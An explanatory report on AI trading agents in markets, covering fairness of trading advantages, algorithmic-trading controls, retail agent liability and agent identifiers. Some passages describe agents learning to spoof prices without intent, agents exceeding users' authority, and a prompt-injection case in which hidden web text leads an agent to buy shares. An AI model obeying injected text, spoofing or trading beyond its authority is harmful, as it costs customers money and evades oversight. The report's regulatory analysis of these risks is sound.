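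Some experiments with "manipulators" do not show that AI agents learn to manipulate markets. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of learning program on cryptocurrency prices, including one they called a manipulator. They gave it a bonus for trading often, so its frequent trading was not something it discovered by itself. Its trades also had no effect on prices, and it had no other programs to deceive.

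All of this evidence comes from simple learning algorithms. Language models differ because their training data includes descriptions of spoofing and of the laws against it. They might therefore avoid spoofing, or they might start using it sooner because they do not have to discover it by trial and error. The tests of language models described above measured returns and biases, so they do not show which is more likely.

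### Could order detection drive large investors away?

AFM worries that algorithms could learn, without deceiving anyone, to be much better at detecting large orders and buying ahead of them. Large investors might then leave public markets for venues where others cannot see their orders. AFM has not measured how likely this is.

Older evidence gives the forecast some support. In Sweden, high-frequency traders began buying alongside institutions only after about seven trading hours, when most of the institutions' buy orders were already complete. If better algorithms could recognize an order within minutes, many more orders would be at risk.

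Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares, and each share it has not yet bought costs two cents more once other traders detect the order. The fund pays an extra $400 if they detect it when it is 80% complete, and an extra $1,600 if they detect it at 20%. If trading on a hidden venue cost $1,000 more than trading undetected on the public market, the fund would stay in the public market if detection came late and leave if it came early. A moderate improvement in detection could therefore cause a sudden move away from public markets.

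Several things could prevent this. Large investors can use learning algorithms of their own to make their orders harder to recognize. If many firms detect the same order, they will compete to sell to the fund as well as to buy ahead of it. On hidden venues, a fund may wait a long time for a seller, and the firms it wants to avoid may be trading there too.

The effect on retail investors would depend on which large investors left public markets. If the best-informed funds moved to hidden venues, public market makers would lose less to better-informed traders and could narrow their spreads, but public prices would reflect less research. If the funds that left were trading for routine reasons, such as investing their members' contributions, a larger share of the remaining orders would come from informed traders. Market makers would then widen their spreads for everyone who stayed, including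 retail investors.

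## When should rules protect people from better traders?

Successful traders take money from less successful ones, so a person's loss to an AI agent is not in itself a reason for a new rule. The case for protecting people is strongest when the agent's profit benefits nobody else, or when the market's operator sold the agent its advantage. It is weakest when the agent's research makes a price more accurate and other people use that price to make decisions.

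### The case for leaving agents alone

Share prices affect which companies can raise money. Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million for a new factory by issuing shares. If its shares trade at $10, it has to issue 10 million. If traders work out that the business is weak and the price falls to $5, it has to issue 20 million, and the owners may decide that the factory isn't worth giving up so much of the company. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2015) argue in *The New Stock Market* that accurate prices steer money towards the most promising projects and also expose bad managers. An agent that makes share prices more accurate can therefore help people who never trade.

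Most people also accept that skill deserves a reward. *Fairness in Financial Markets* (Angel and McCabe, 2010) points out that some investors can hire the best analysts, and that Warren Buffett is more skilled than most. It would be hard to ban trading on better forecasts without also banning research.

Protecting slower traders can also widen the spread that everyone pays. A fast maker that sees part of a large order trade on one exchange may cancel its offers on others, as makers did on Canada's Alpha exchange. Critics call this "electronic front running". Fox and colleagues argue that if a rule prevented it, makers would lose more to well-informed funds and would widen their spreads. The funds would still gain overall, but a person buying 100 shares would pay the wider spread without benefiting from the rule. This argument is plausible, but neither of the two studies of Alpha found that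 trading became cheaper across the market.

Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg later wrote a book, also called *The New Stock Market*, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. According to CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2019), they expect even opponents of insider trading to document its effects on wealth, price accuracy and liquidity. Proposed policies range from subsidizing research to taxing trades, and Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe the effects of such policies on people's welfare as "largely unexplored". With so little evidence, the side that bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

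### Why somebody has to lose

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that prices cannot reflect all available information if that information is costly to gather. If a share's price jumped to its real value as soon as a researcher tried to buy, the researcher could not recover the cost of the research and everyone else would learn the value for free, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, the price would reveal nothing and it would become worthwhile for someone to start, so neither situation can last.

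In their model, research pays only because of noise, which means changes in supply or demand that have nothing to do with what the share is worth. When the price rises, other traders can't tell whether researchers have found good news or fewer shares happen to be for sale. Researchers can therefore buy at less than the full value. More people take up research until it is no more attractive than trading without it. At that point,

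1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n

Here ρ² measures how much of the researchers' knowledge the price reveals, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The cost of research is c, and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. The quality of the research, n, compares the uncertainty that research can remove with the uncertainty it can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. Halving the cost of research raises ρ² to about 0.95. The model therefore predicts more accurate prices if AI agents make research cheaper.

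The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes the price less accurate at first, but it also makes research more profitable, which attracts just enough new researchers to restore the accuracy. Researchers need some traders to lose money to them, but having more of those traders doesn't make the price more accurate. If a prediction market worked like this model, advertising to casual bettors would bring in more professionals to trade against them, and its forecasts would be no more accurate.

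One trader's gain is another's loss when both are measured against what a share is really worth. If 20 researchers spend $1,000 each, other traders have to lose at least $20,000 to them, or some of the researchers will stop doing research. But if only a few firms can get the information, competition may not push their profits down to the cost of research. Other traders then lose more than is needed to fund the research that keeps prices accurate. Grossman and Stiglitz avoided this problem by assuming that anyone could buy the same information at the same cost.

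Some people knowingly accept losing to better traders. In the model, the losers have chosen to save the cost of research and are no worse off overall than the researchers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described two other kinds of willing loser in February 2026, according to MyToken. "Hedgers" trade to reduce a risk they already face. "Info buyers" fund an automated market maker, expecting it to lose money, because they can learn from its trades. A shipping company might spend $10,000 this way for a good forecast of whether a port will close.

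Many people who lose money on Kalshi seem to simply bet badly. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades and found that people bet on "yes" too often in markets that mostly end in "no". Market makers' gains from these bets help cover their losses to better-informed traders, so the people who overpay for "yes" are subsidizing the information in Kalshi's prices.

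### The case for protection

Grossman and Stiglitz did not claim that accurate prices are worth what they cost. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) had shown that knowing something first can be very profitable for one person and worthless to society. In its example, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims on corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their bad-year claims, buy good-year claims, and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it, prices adjust and each person still has 200. The secret creates no extra corn, so the informed trader's extra 133 units come from other people.

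The result changes if people can still decide what to produce. Hirshleifer added a choice between an investment that pays off only in a good year and one that pays off only in a bad year. If everyone knows the year will be good, everyone makes the useful investment. But someone who knows it secretly still makes the useless one, because uninformed people will pay more for the claims it produces. Information helps society here only if it spreads while people still have time to act on it.

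Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, applied this reasoning to high-frequency trading. If two people share one umbrella and only one of them knows when it will rain, that person will always have it on wet days, but there is still only one umbrella. Trading firms also spend money to get this kind of advantage. Fox and colleagues report that one firm, Virtu, spent about $65 million on communications and data processing in 2013 and another $78 million on its 151 employees. Stiglitz argues that fast traders also take profits from people who study the real economy, and that those people then do less research. Weller later found evidence of this effect.

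Fox and colleagues are less sure that fast trading discourages research. They distinguish people who study a company for weeks from people who race to trade on an announcement. Racers have to trade everything at once, so fast market makers can spot them more easily than researchers, who can spread their orders over days. If market makers mostly use their speed to avoid losing to racers, they can offer narrower spreads, which makes research more profitable. Fox and colleagues concluded that the efficiency arguments for and against banning electronic front running were too evenly balanced to settle the question.

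Fox and colleagues call another practice, slow-market arbitrage, "unquestionably undesirable", although they suspect it is rare. Suppose a fast firm is selling shares at $161.15 when someone on another exchange offers them at $161.13. The firm sees the better offer before it appears on the public price feed. A customer buys from the firm at $161.15, and the firm immediately replaces the shares at $161.13. Ordinary traders lose the chance to buy at the better price and get nothing in return, whether or not they have done any research.

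The case for protection is also strong when the market operator sells the advantage. People can learn to forecast better, but they can't get a betting rebate reserved for customers who bet $20 million a year. The operator has a reason to keep its terms unequal, especially if it owns the platform its largest customers use, as some racetracks do. Exchanges have similar conflicts of interest. In 2012, the SEC fined the New York Stock Exchange $5 million for sending prices to paying subscribers before sending them to the public feed.

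Finally, a market can fail if too many people leave. Fox and colleagues imagine a $60 share that is about to rise or fall by a dollar on news. If one order in 100 comes from someone who already knows the news, a market maker can break even by buying at $59.99 and selling at $60.01. Suppose 90 of the 99 uninformed traders then leave. One order in ten is now informed, so the market maker has to buy at $59.90 and sell at $60.10. The spread grows from two cents to 20, giving the remaining nine a reason to leave too. Each person who leaves makes trading more expensive for the others, so a market can shrink even if most people want it to keep going. Regulators don't know how close any real market is to failing this way.

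### What is the market for?

The value of an accurate price depends on who uses it, and investors and managers use share prices. Fox and colleagues also want a share market to help people save and spread their risks, to feel fair, and to avoid wasting resources. These goals can conflict, since a rule that makes research more profitable may also widen the bid-ask spread that savers pay.

The argument for leaving skilled agents alone is much weaker at a racetrack than on a stock exchange. Racetrack odds don't guide investment in factories, and the final odds appear too late even for other bettors. Much of a betting pool's value is the enjoyment people get from it. *WTF Is Going On*, a newsletter article about prediction markets, notes that people have been happy to lose money gambling for thousands of years. Their losses are partly the price of entertainment, and better traders raise that price.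 In Elite Turf Club's example, syndicates increase other bettors' losses from 20% of their stakes to 22.5%. Someone willing to lose $100 a month could then bet about $444 instead of $500, and more accurate odds do little to make up for that.

Vitalik Buterin, an investor in Polymarket, has both defended and criticised prediction markets. In December 2025, he defended them as a cleaner signal of uncertainty than social media, as Chepkova (2025) reported in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Defends Prediction Markets, Calling Them 'Healthier' Than Stocks*. Two months later, he complained that platforms were drifting towards sports and short-term crypto bets that have "dopamine value" but give society little information. Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might Be Gambling* quotes him as seeing nothing fundamentally wrong with taking money from people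 with "dumb opinions". But he called it "cursed" to rely on this too much, because it gives platforms a reason to seek out such people.

Whether rules should protect people from better traders probably depends on the contract. A good forecast of whether a hurricane will close a port helps companies plan, but they learn almost nothing from a five-minute contract on the price of Bitcoin, since they can already look up the price. On December 4, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, replaced blanket bans on some contracts with a two-step public-interest test, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). A day earlier, the CFTC had proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers. A public-interest test can keep out contracts that do more harm than good, but it doesn't determine which advantages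 traders should be allowed in the contracts that remain.

### Three questions about an advantage

Angel and McCabe distinguish fair procedures, in which everyone follows the same rules, from fair outcomes. They also discuss seven kinds of fairness that Shefrin and Statman proposed, including equal information, equal processing power, efficient prices and protection from one's own impulses. Nobody could satisfy all seven. For example, equal processing power, taken literally, would rule out most AI agents, including some that make prices more efficient. Three narrower questions are more useful to a rule-maker.

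**Is the advantage open to all on equal terms?** Angel and McCabe consider it fair for exchanges to rent out space next to their computers, because any trader can rent it at a published price. A rebate or data feed available only to selected customers would fail this test. But passing it isn't enough. Any firm can buy the rented space and data feeds that slow-market arbitrage depends on, yet Fox and colleagues think this arbitrage makes ordinary traders worse off. Equal terms also do little for retail traders who can't afford the published price.

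Following Hirshleifer's argument, a rule-maker could ask whether a trader profits from bringing new information to the market or only from arriving earlier. If the price would have reached the same level anyway before anyone needed it for a decision, the trader was only earlier. Trading on a company's results three seconds early almost never matters, while doing so three months early might stop a bad investment.

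**Are the losers informed and free to leave?** America's Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines a practice in consumer finance as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. People can stay away from a betting pool if they know that syndicates bet in the last seconds, but those who trust the odds on the screen don't know about the risk, and they can't withdraw a bet once they have made it. Warnings do little for someone with a gambling problem.

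### Two invented agents

Imagine two AI agents that each make $100,000 a year on a prediction market. One studies weather records and shipping data, and often works out days in advance that a storm will close a port. The other relies on speed instead of forecasts. It pays the platform for a faster data feed and takes outdated offers before their owners can cancel them.

The forecasting agent trades through an ordinary account, on the same terms as other customers. If it pushes the market's estimate of the chance of a closure from 20% to 60% two days early, shipping companies have time to change their routes. The people who sold to it at 20 cents lose money, but they chose to bet on the weather against traders who might know more. A rule-maker should leave this agent alone, but could require the platform to tell customers how much people like them usually lose.

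If the same agent bet at a racetrack, its forecasts would do much less good but would still cost other bettors money. Banning it would be hard to justify, because skilled human bettors do the same thing. If the track also paid the agent a rebate, the simplest remedy would be to end the rebate or offer it to everyone.

The fast agent does much worse. If the platform sells the feed only to chosen firms, the agent's advantage isn't open to all. If anyone can buy the feed, Angel and McCabe's argument about fair procedures would apply. But the agent still contributes almost nothing, since the price would have changed a moment later without it. Its immediate victims may be professional market makers who understand the risk, but they will widen their spreads, and the customers who pay the wider spreads may never learn why.

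A rule-maker could deal with the fast agent without banning it. Fox and colleagues lean towards delaying private data feeds until the public feed has carried the same prices, provided this is cheap to do. A prediction market platform could send its data to everyone at the same time. This would remove the advantage of getting data early, whether the trader was a person, a simple script or an AI agent, without affecting the forecasting agent's research.

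Agents built on language models will often be harder to judge, because much of their advantage comes from reading public documents quickly. Suppose an agent reads a 200-page court ruling in 20 seconds and buys shares in the company that won. Its purchase adds information to the price if no other trader would have understood the ruling that day. But if 50 other agents would have bought the same shares a second later, the purchase only moves the price a second sooner. The more such agents there are, the less information each one adds, even though the fastest may still make the same profit.

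## Who is responsible for an agent's trades?

A trading firm in Europe or the United States is responsible for every order its programs send, including programs it bought. Regulators wrote these rules for firms with engineers, risk managers and compliance staff. A retail customer who connects an AI agent to a brokerage account has none of these. Market manipulation law is also harder to apply to programs that learn, because American spoofing law depends on what a person intended, and a program may learn to spoof without anyone intending it.

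### What a firm must do before its algorithm trades

The main European law on algorithmic trading is Article 17 of MiFID II, a directive that has governed the EU's financial markets since January 2018. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what firms must do to comply. Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU. Firms must tell their regulator that they trade by algorithm, and high-frequency firms need authorization even if they trade only their own money.

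EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which guides national regulators but does not bind them, a program is trading algorithmically if it decides an order's price, size, timing or any other detail except where to send it. This holds even if a person approves each order before it goes out. A program that only points out an opportunity does not count, as long as a person then works out the order.

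Firms have to test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. They check that it communicates properly with the exchange, simulate how it behaves in turbulent markets, and then release it gradually. Their computers must also be able to handle twice the heaviest trading of the past six months.

Once the algorithm is running, every order must pass pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Suppose a share trades at €10, and a misplaced decimal point makes a program offer 50,000 shares at €1. A limit on the value of a single order might let this through, since it appears to be worth only €50,000. A rule against selling at more than 5% below the market price would block it. RTS 6 therefore requires several kinds of control, including caps on the number of shares and messages. Another control switches off a strategy after a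 set number of repeated trades, until a staff member restarts it.

If these controls fail, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once, an ability RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". High-frequency firms must also keep a time-ordered record of every order and cancellation. Each year, firms assess their own compliance with RTS 6, and senior management must approve the assessment.

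The American market access rule, 15c3-5, is narrower, with few requirements for how anyone should design or test an algorithm. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* describes its purpose as keeping the risks of market access from endangering financial stability. Before the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name. A broker must now block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes, and it generally cannot leave these checks to the customer.

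In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after failing to apply the rule properly. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, and old code on the eighth began trading out of control. The firm made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It had no check that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders that had come in. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

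Such controls are good at catching orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced. They do little to stop manipulation or tacit collusion, because an order for 500 shares at the market price looks normal whatever its purpose. RTS 6 requires firms to run separate surveillance for manipulation, which mostly happens after the order is sent.

Many of the markets that people share with bots also fall outside these rules. Neither the EU rules nor the American market access rule covers a racetrack's betting pool, and the American rule doesn't cover Kalshi's event contracts because it applies to securities. In 2015 the CFTC proposed broader rules for algorithmic trading in futures, which would have given it access to firms' source code. Firms objected that this would put their most valuable secrets at risk. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and left exchanges to decide most of the details.

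### Tracing an order to its algorithm

A regulator who sees suspicious orders needs to know which program produced them. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect in May 2013, required traders to label algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm. MiFID II later extended labeling across the EU.

An order in a European market can now carry one code for whoever decided to make the trade and another for whoever chose how to carry it out. Each code identifies either a person or an algorithm. Suppose a firm's algorithm 17 repeatedly posts large offers to buy and cancels them as soon as algorithm 23 has sold. The regulator can link the two algorithms' orders even if thousands of others arrived in between, and can ask the firm who runs the algorithms. The exchange and the regulator see the codes, but other traders do not, so a retail trader cannot tell whether the other side of a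 trade is a machine.

Firms choose their own codes, which makes the codes less useful for studying AI agents. If 30 firms use the same vendor's model, it may appear under 30 different codes, and the regulator could not tell from the codes that one flaw could affect all 30 firms. An algorithm may also keep its old code after retraining, even if it behaves quite differently.

The labels contain even less information about retail agents. The code for a trading decision identifies who within the firm made it. When a customer makes the decision, the broker identifies the customer, but the label need not show that the customer delegated the decision to a language model.

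American rules put more weight on people. Since 2017, the people mainly responsible for designing a brokerage firm's stock-trading algorithms have had to pass an exam and register with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. CME, a large futures exchange, requires traders to mark whether a person or a program entered an order, but the marker does not identify the program.

### The typing error behind the Nordic crash

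On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in pieces. The trader cancelled the order within minutes, but the algorithm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the main Swedish index briefly fell by about 8%.

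Citigroup's system had produced 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines and could dismiss them all without scrolling down. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. A person made the original mistake and the algorithm worked as designed, so the crash is better evidence of weak controls than of unpredictable programs.

The crash led ESMA and national regulators to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. ESMA found that most firms had them but that practices varied and were "not always robust". Under its guidance, firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order go ahead if the trader confirms it. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting up the order.

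ESMA also wants firms to apply limits to the whole order as well as to each piece. If a firm caps orders at €1 million and an algorithm splits a mistaken €1 billion order into 2,000 pieces of €500,000, every piece would pass. A limit on the original order would stop all of them, and a limit on the running total would stop a program that got stuck in a loop and kept selling, as Knight's did.

For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade their own money follow the rules. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were better than those in a similar 2018 review. Most kept a complete list of their algorithms, often noting each one's purpose and who was allowed to run it.

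Other parts of the system were weaker. Some firms left whole requirements out of their self-assessments. At some, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Several firms looked for misconduct mainly after trading, not during testing, which is a poor way to catch a program that has learned to manipulate prices. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had asked two of the ten firms to formally attest that they had made the required improvements.

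The review suggests that firms have learned to stop obvious errors. It does not show how often their algorithms still go wrong, because the FCA did not publish incident rates or say how many firms had each weakness. The firms reviewed were also specialists whose whole business depends on algorithms, so a bank or fund that has just bought its first AI trading system may well do worse.

### Programs that change after the test

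Testing an algorithm before it trades is most useful if the algorithm does not change afterwards. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm retests an algorithm whenever an update increases its average order by more than 10%. The algorithm recalibrates every week, and its average order grows by 3% each time. No update triggers a test, but after 24 weeks the average order has about doubled. If the firm instead compared each version with the last tested version, it would retest in the fourth week, by which point the average order would have grown by more than 12%.

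ESMA says a firm should consider new tests when, for example, it retrains a machine-learning component, replaces an outside provider or changes a data feed. Changes are harder to notice for a firm that rents a language model, because the developer can update the model without changing the firm's code. The firm would need either a contract that fixes the model's version or regular tests of its own to check whether the model has started to respond differently to the same news.

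According to ESMA, a firm that buys an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6, even if it depends on the vendor for some of the work. The firm's contract should let it see the vendor's test records, and it must be able to stop the algorithm without the vendor's consent. The FCA's findings suggest that firms fall short of this standard. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some poorly understood how the vendors had developed them.

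ESMA also expects a firm's compliance staff to understand in general terms how its algorithms work, and the firm to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm can do this for a program that sells when a price falls below a set level, but it is much harder for a large neural network. The firm can record the news a model received and the order it then placed, but these records do not reliably show why the model placed that order. ESMA does not specify how good an explanation has to be, so national regulators could apply very different standards.

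The EU's AI Act adds little. It imposes strict requirements on uses it classifies as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, but algorithmic trading is not on the list, which is reviewed annually. A trading system may still have to meet transparency requirements if it interacts directly with people, according to a summary of the briefing by the law firm Linklaters. A broker's chat agent would probably have to tell its user that it is an AI. The requirement would not help a person who sells shares to that agent on an exchange, because they have no conversation with it.

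### When the customer brings the agent

According to the financial comparison site Finder, Robinhood has reported about 200,000 agent accounts, which have traded more than $1.6 billion of assets. That averages about $8,000 per account, which is a substantial sum for some customers.

Robinhood holds customers responsible for their agents' trades. Its *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for what their agents do and that all investment decisions are theirs. Its *Put institutional power to work* adds that customers "assume all risk" and that Robinhood does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents.

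Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* uses stronger wording, making users "solely responsible" for keeping the agent's activity legal. The agreement covers employees who tested Robinhood's own agent before its release, not customers, but it shows how the company has thought about the risk.

Robinhood's position is reasonable for some losses. The customer chooses the goal, the amount of money and whether to approve each trade. If a customer tells an agent to gamble on volatile shares and loses, the broker shouldn't have to pay. Otherwise customers could keep the profits from risky bets and pass the losses to the broker. Robinhood also may not know what instructions the customer gave to an agent from outside the company.

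The argument is weaker for the agents that Robinhood introduced in its app in September. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it compares following an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. But a friend does not usually have permission to place orders in your account. Robinhood also chooses which models customers can use and supplies the agents' trading tools. The employee agreement calls the agent a "first-party experience" that combines another company's language model with tools, skills and memory connected to Robinhood's systems.

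Under the agreement, a retail agent can also fall far short of the standard that applies to professionals. An automation could run as often as once a minute. Switching the agent off would stop new instructions but would not cancel orders it had already placed, whereas a European trading firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. If an agent has posted 20 offers to buy different shares and the customer switches it off after bad news, all 20 could still trade unless somebody cancels them separately.

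Robinhood cannot avoid a regulator's requirements with a disclaimer in its customer agreement. The market access rule applies to the broker that sends an order to an exchange, whether a person or a program chose the trade. However, retail brokers often pass orders to larger trading firms. Those firms may check an order's size and price without knowing that an agent placed it, and they cannot check whether it matches what the customer asked for.

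FINRA takes a similar view of its own rules. Ruppert, who oversees FINRA's regulatory operations, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that the rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply when a brokerage firm uses AI. Ruppert also warns that agents may exceed the authority users meant to give them and that their decisions can be hard to trace. FINRA's position means that a firm must supervise an agent it uses itself, but doesn't settle how much the firm must supervise a customer's agent.

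FINRA's oversight report for 2027 suggests that brokerage firms give AI agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, keep detailed logs, and establish clear authority to shut agents down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. These suggestions are not rules, but it is odd to advise firms to keep their own agents away from trading systems while some of them invite millions of customers to connect agents to those systems. A separate account with limited money is a partial answer because it caps what the agent can lose.

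In their June 2026 letter to the SEC on herding, House Democrats also challenged the brokers' approach. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as an investment adviser. They are concerned that calling the agent a third-party tool could leave nobody providing the protections investors expect from a registered broker.

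In the letter, the members urge the SEC to revisit the issues in a 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' prediction software. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) notes that the letter is a request for information, not an accusation or a ban. The members asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

One question concerns prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Suppose a web page about a small company contains hidden text telling agents to buy its shares. A customer's agent obeys, the price rises, and the person who planted the text sells. That person has committed fraud but may be impossible to find. The customer did not ask for the trade, the broker received what looked like a normal order, and the developer never saw the page. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer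 would bear the loss.

European law also leaves this question open. An agent that chooses the size and timing of an order is engaged in algorithmic trading under ESMA's definition, even if the customer approves the order. But the EU's rules on algorithmic trading (RTS 6) bind investment firms, and an ordinary customer is not one. If a broker gives a customer direct electronic access to an exchange, the broker is responsible for the customer's compliance. Ordinary online brokerage does not normally count as direct access, because the customer cannot control an order's timing to a fraction of a second.

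ESMA says that when one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm counts as trading by algorithm. Its example involves two firms. If national regulators applied the same reasoning to customers' agents, brokers such as Scalable Capital would have to ensure that agents they did not build were tested. If regulators do not apply it, a fund that uses an AI agent must test it, while thousands of customers could run the same agent untested.

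### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell 1,000 shares for as much as possible. The agent places false orders to buy, sells the shares for two cents more each, and cancels the false orders. The customer gains $20 without ever having heard of this tactic, which is called spoofing. Simple learning programs have discovered it in simulations.

American futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the order trades. Under CFTC guidance, recklessness is not enough. In the stock market, the SEC relies on broader bans on manipulation and fraud, under which the trader's state of mind also matters. The customer in the example did not plan to cancel anything, and the law does not treat a program as a person with its own intentions, so there may be nobody who has committed the offense.

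In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first trader to be criminally tried for spoofing. Prosecutors showed his intent partly through his programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act like a decoy. If a program had learned the same tactic from a goal of maximizing profit, there would have been no such request to testify about. Developers are even harder to convict. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for another spoofer, but the judge threw out one charge, the jury could not agree on the rest, and the government dropped the case in 2019.

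An owner who learns what the agent is doing and leaves it running has a weaker defense. Logs showing that the owner read about the cancelled orders would help prove intent. The CFTC has a separate rule against reckless deception, which might apply to someone who ignored obvious warnings. But both approaches give owners a reason not to look closely at how their agents make money.

Contracts do not fully settle who is responsible for an agent's trades. Robinhood's employee agreement makes testers responsible for manipulation by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". This clause may determine who pays if the company suffers a loss, but it cannot make testers guilty of an offense that requires intent if they had none.

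The EU's Market Abuse Regulation focuses more on effects. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation specifically mentions algorithmic strategies. A regulator could therefore act against the trades in the example without proving that the customer meant to mislead anyone. However, the EU requires member states to punish serious manipulation as a crime only when it is intentional.

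The European approach suits learning programs better because a firm can't defend its program simply by saying that nobody instructed the program to spoof. This gives firms a reason to test for manipulation before it happens. Byrd found that training a program to avoid spoofing reduced its profit, so a firm that faces no penalty for unintended spoofing has little incentive to train its program this way.

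Judging orders by their effects also has drawbacks. Market makers cancel most of their offers for honest reasons, such as a price change on another exchange. If regulators treated every misleading signal as abuse, market makers might post fewer offers and widen their spreads. Regulators therefore have to look for patterns, such as large offers that disappear each time a small order on the opposite side trades. This approach could also penalize a retail customer for conduct they neither understood nor could have prevented. It would be fairer to make the customer give up the $20 profit and to reserve fines for firms that should have tested the agent.

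### Giving agents an identity

One way to make responsibility clearer is to give each agent an identifier, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed for AI systems generally in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). A broker could use the identifier to find out which model an agent uses, who runs the agent and whether the agent has caused problems before. The identifier could accompany every order, as the codes for firms' algorithms do in Europe.

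A shared identifier would fill the gap that firms' own codes leave. If 1,000 accounts at ten brokers sold the same shares within a minute, the identifier would show whether they all ran on one model. Regulators could then ask the developer what happened, instead of trying to contact 1,000 customers.

A basic system for identifying agents' orders would take little work at brokers that already require a separate account for agents. Robinhood, for example, knows which orders come from agent accounts and could pass that information to the firms that handle them. A fuller system would need an agreed standard, changes to exchanges' systems and somebody to maintain a register of identifiers. Only regulators and exchanges should have access to the identifiers, since trading firms could use them to trade ahead of a popular model's users.

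The simplest way to evade labeling is to have an agent use an ordinary account through the broker's website, as a person would. Schwab blocks agents that log in this way without authorization, but detecting them will get harder as they behave more like people. A user could also run a freely downloadable model and label it as something else. Even an accurate label provides only part of the relevant information, because two copies of the same model can trade very differently if one customer asks for steady income and another asks it to chase trends.

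Before giving an agent access, a broker would run a "know your agent" check, adapted from the rules that require banks and brokers to verify their customers' identities. The broker would confirm who built the agent, whose money it is trading and what it may do with that money. The agent might then receive a digital credential that limits it to trading, say, $500 a day in large companies' shares, and the broker would reject any order outside those limits.

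Such a credential is most useful against agents that exceed their authority, such as one that tries to buy options when its owner has allowed only shares. It would not stop bad trades within the limits, and a thief with a customer's login could connect a new agent that passed every check. Almazora reports that FINRA has seen a notable increase in criminals taking over accounts with stolen logins. Criminals have also used brokerage employees' logins to push up the prices of small companies' shares.

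Checks also cost more for small developers than for large ones. If brokers had to examine each agent thoroughly, many would accept only agents from a few big companies. The agents would be easier to supervise but more alike, so the same mistake could spread through more accounts. Regulators could reduce the problem by letting one approved body check an agent on behalf of all brokers.

The AFM, the Dutch regulator, has focused on how trading algorithms change and suggests that firms keep records of retraining. With a record of each version, an investigator could find out whether a program began to manipulate prices after a particular update, and the firm could return to an earlier version. A firm that retrains 40 algorithms on each of 250 trading days would have to track 10,000 versions a year. A large firm would mostly need storage for this, but somebody would also have to be able to test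 the old versions.

Firms could weaken such records by calling frequent changes "recalibration" and recording only major retraining. Agents built on language models can also change without any retraining. According to Robinhood's employee agreement, its agent keeps a memory of past interactions, which influences what it does later. To reproduce a trade, an investigator would need the model version and the agent's memory, instructions and sources at the time of the trade. Keeping all of this for retail customers would mean storing a lot of personal information.

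### Who should pay?

Identifiers and records help to find the people behind an agent, but they don't determine which of them should pay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) looks for answers in the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on behalf of others. An employer or client (the "principal") often knows less than the agent does and must let the agent make some decisions. The law therefore requires agents to be loyal, take care and stay within their authority, and it holds principals responsible for much of what their agents do for them.

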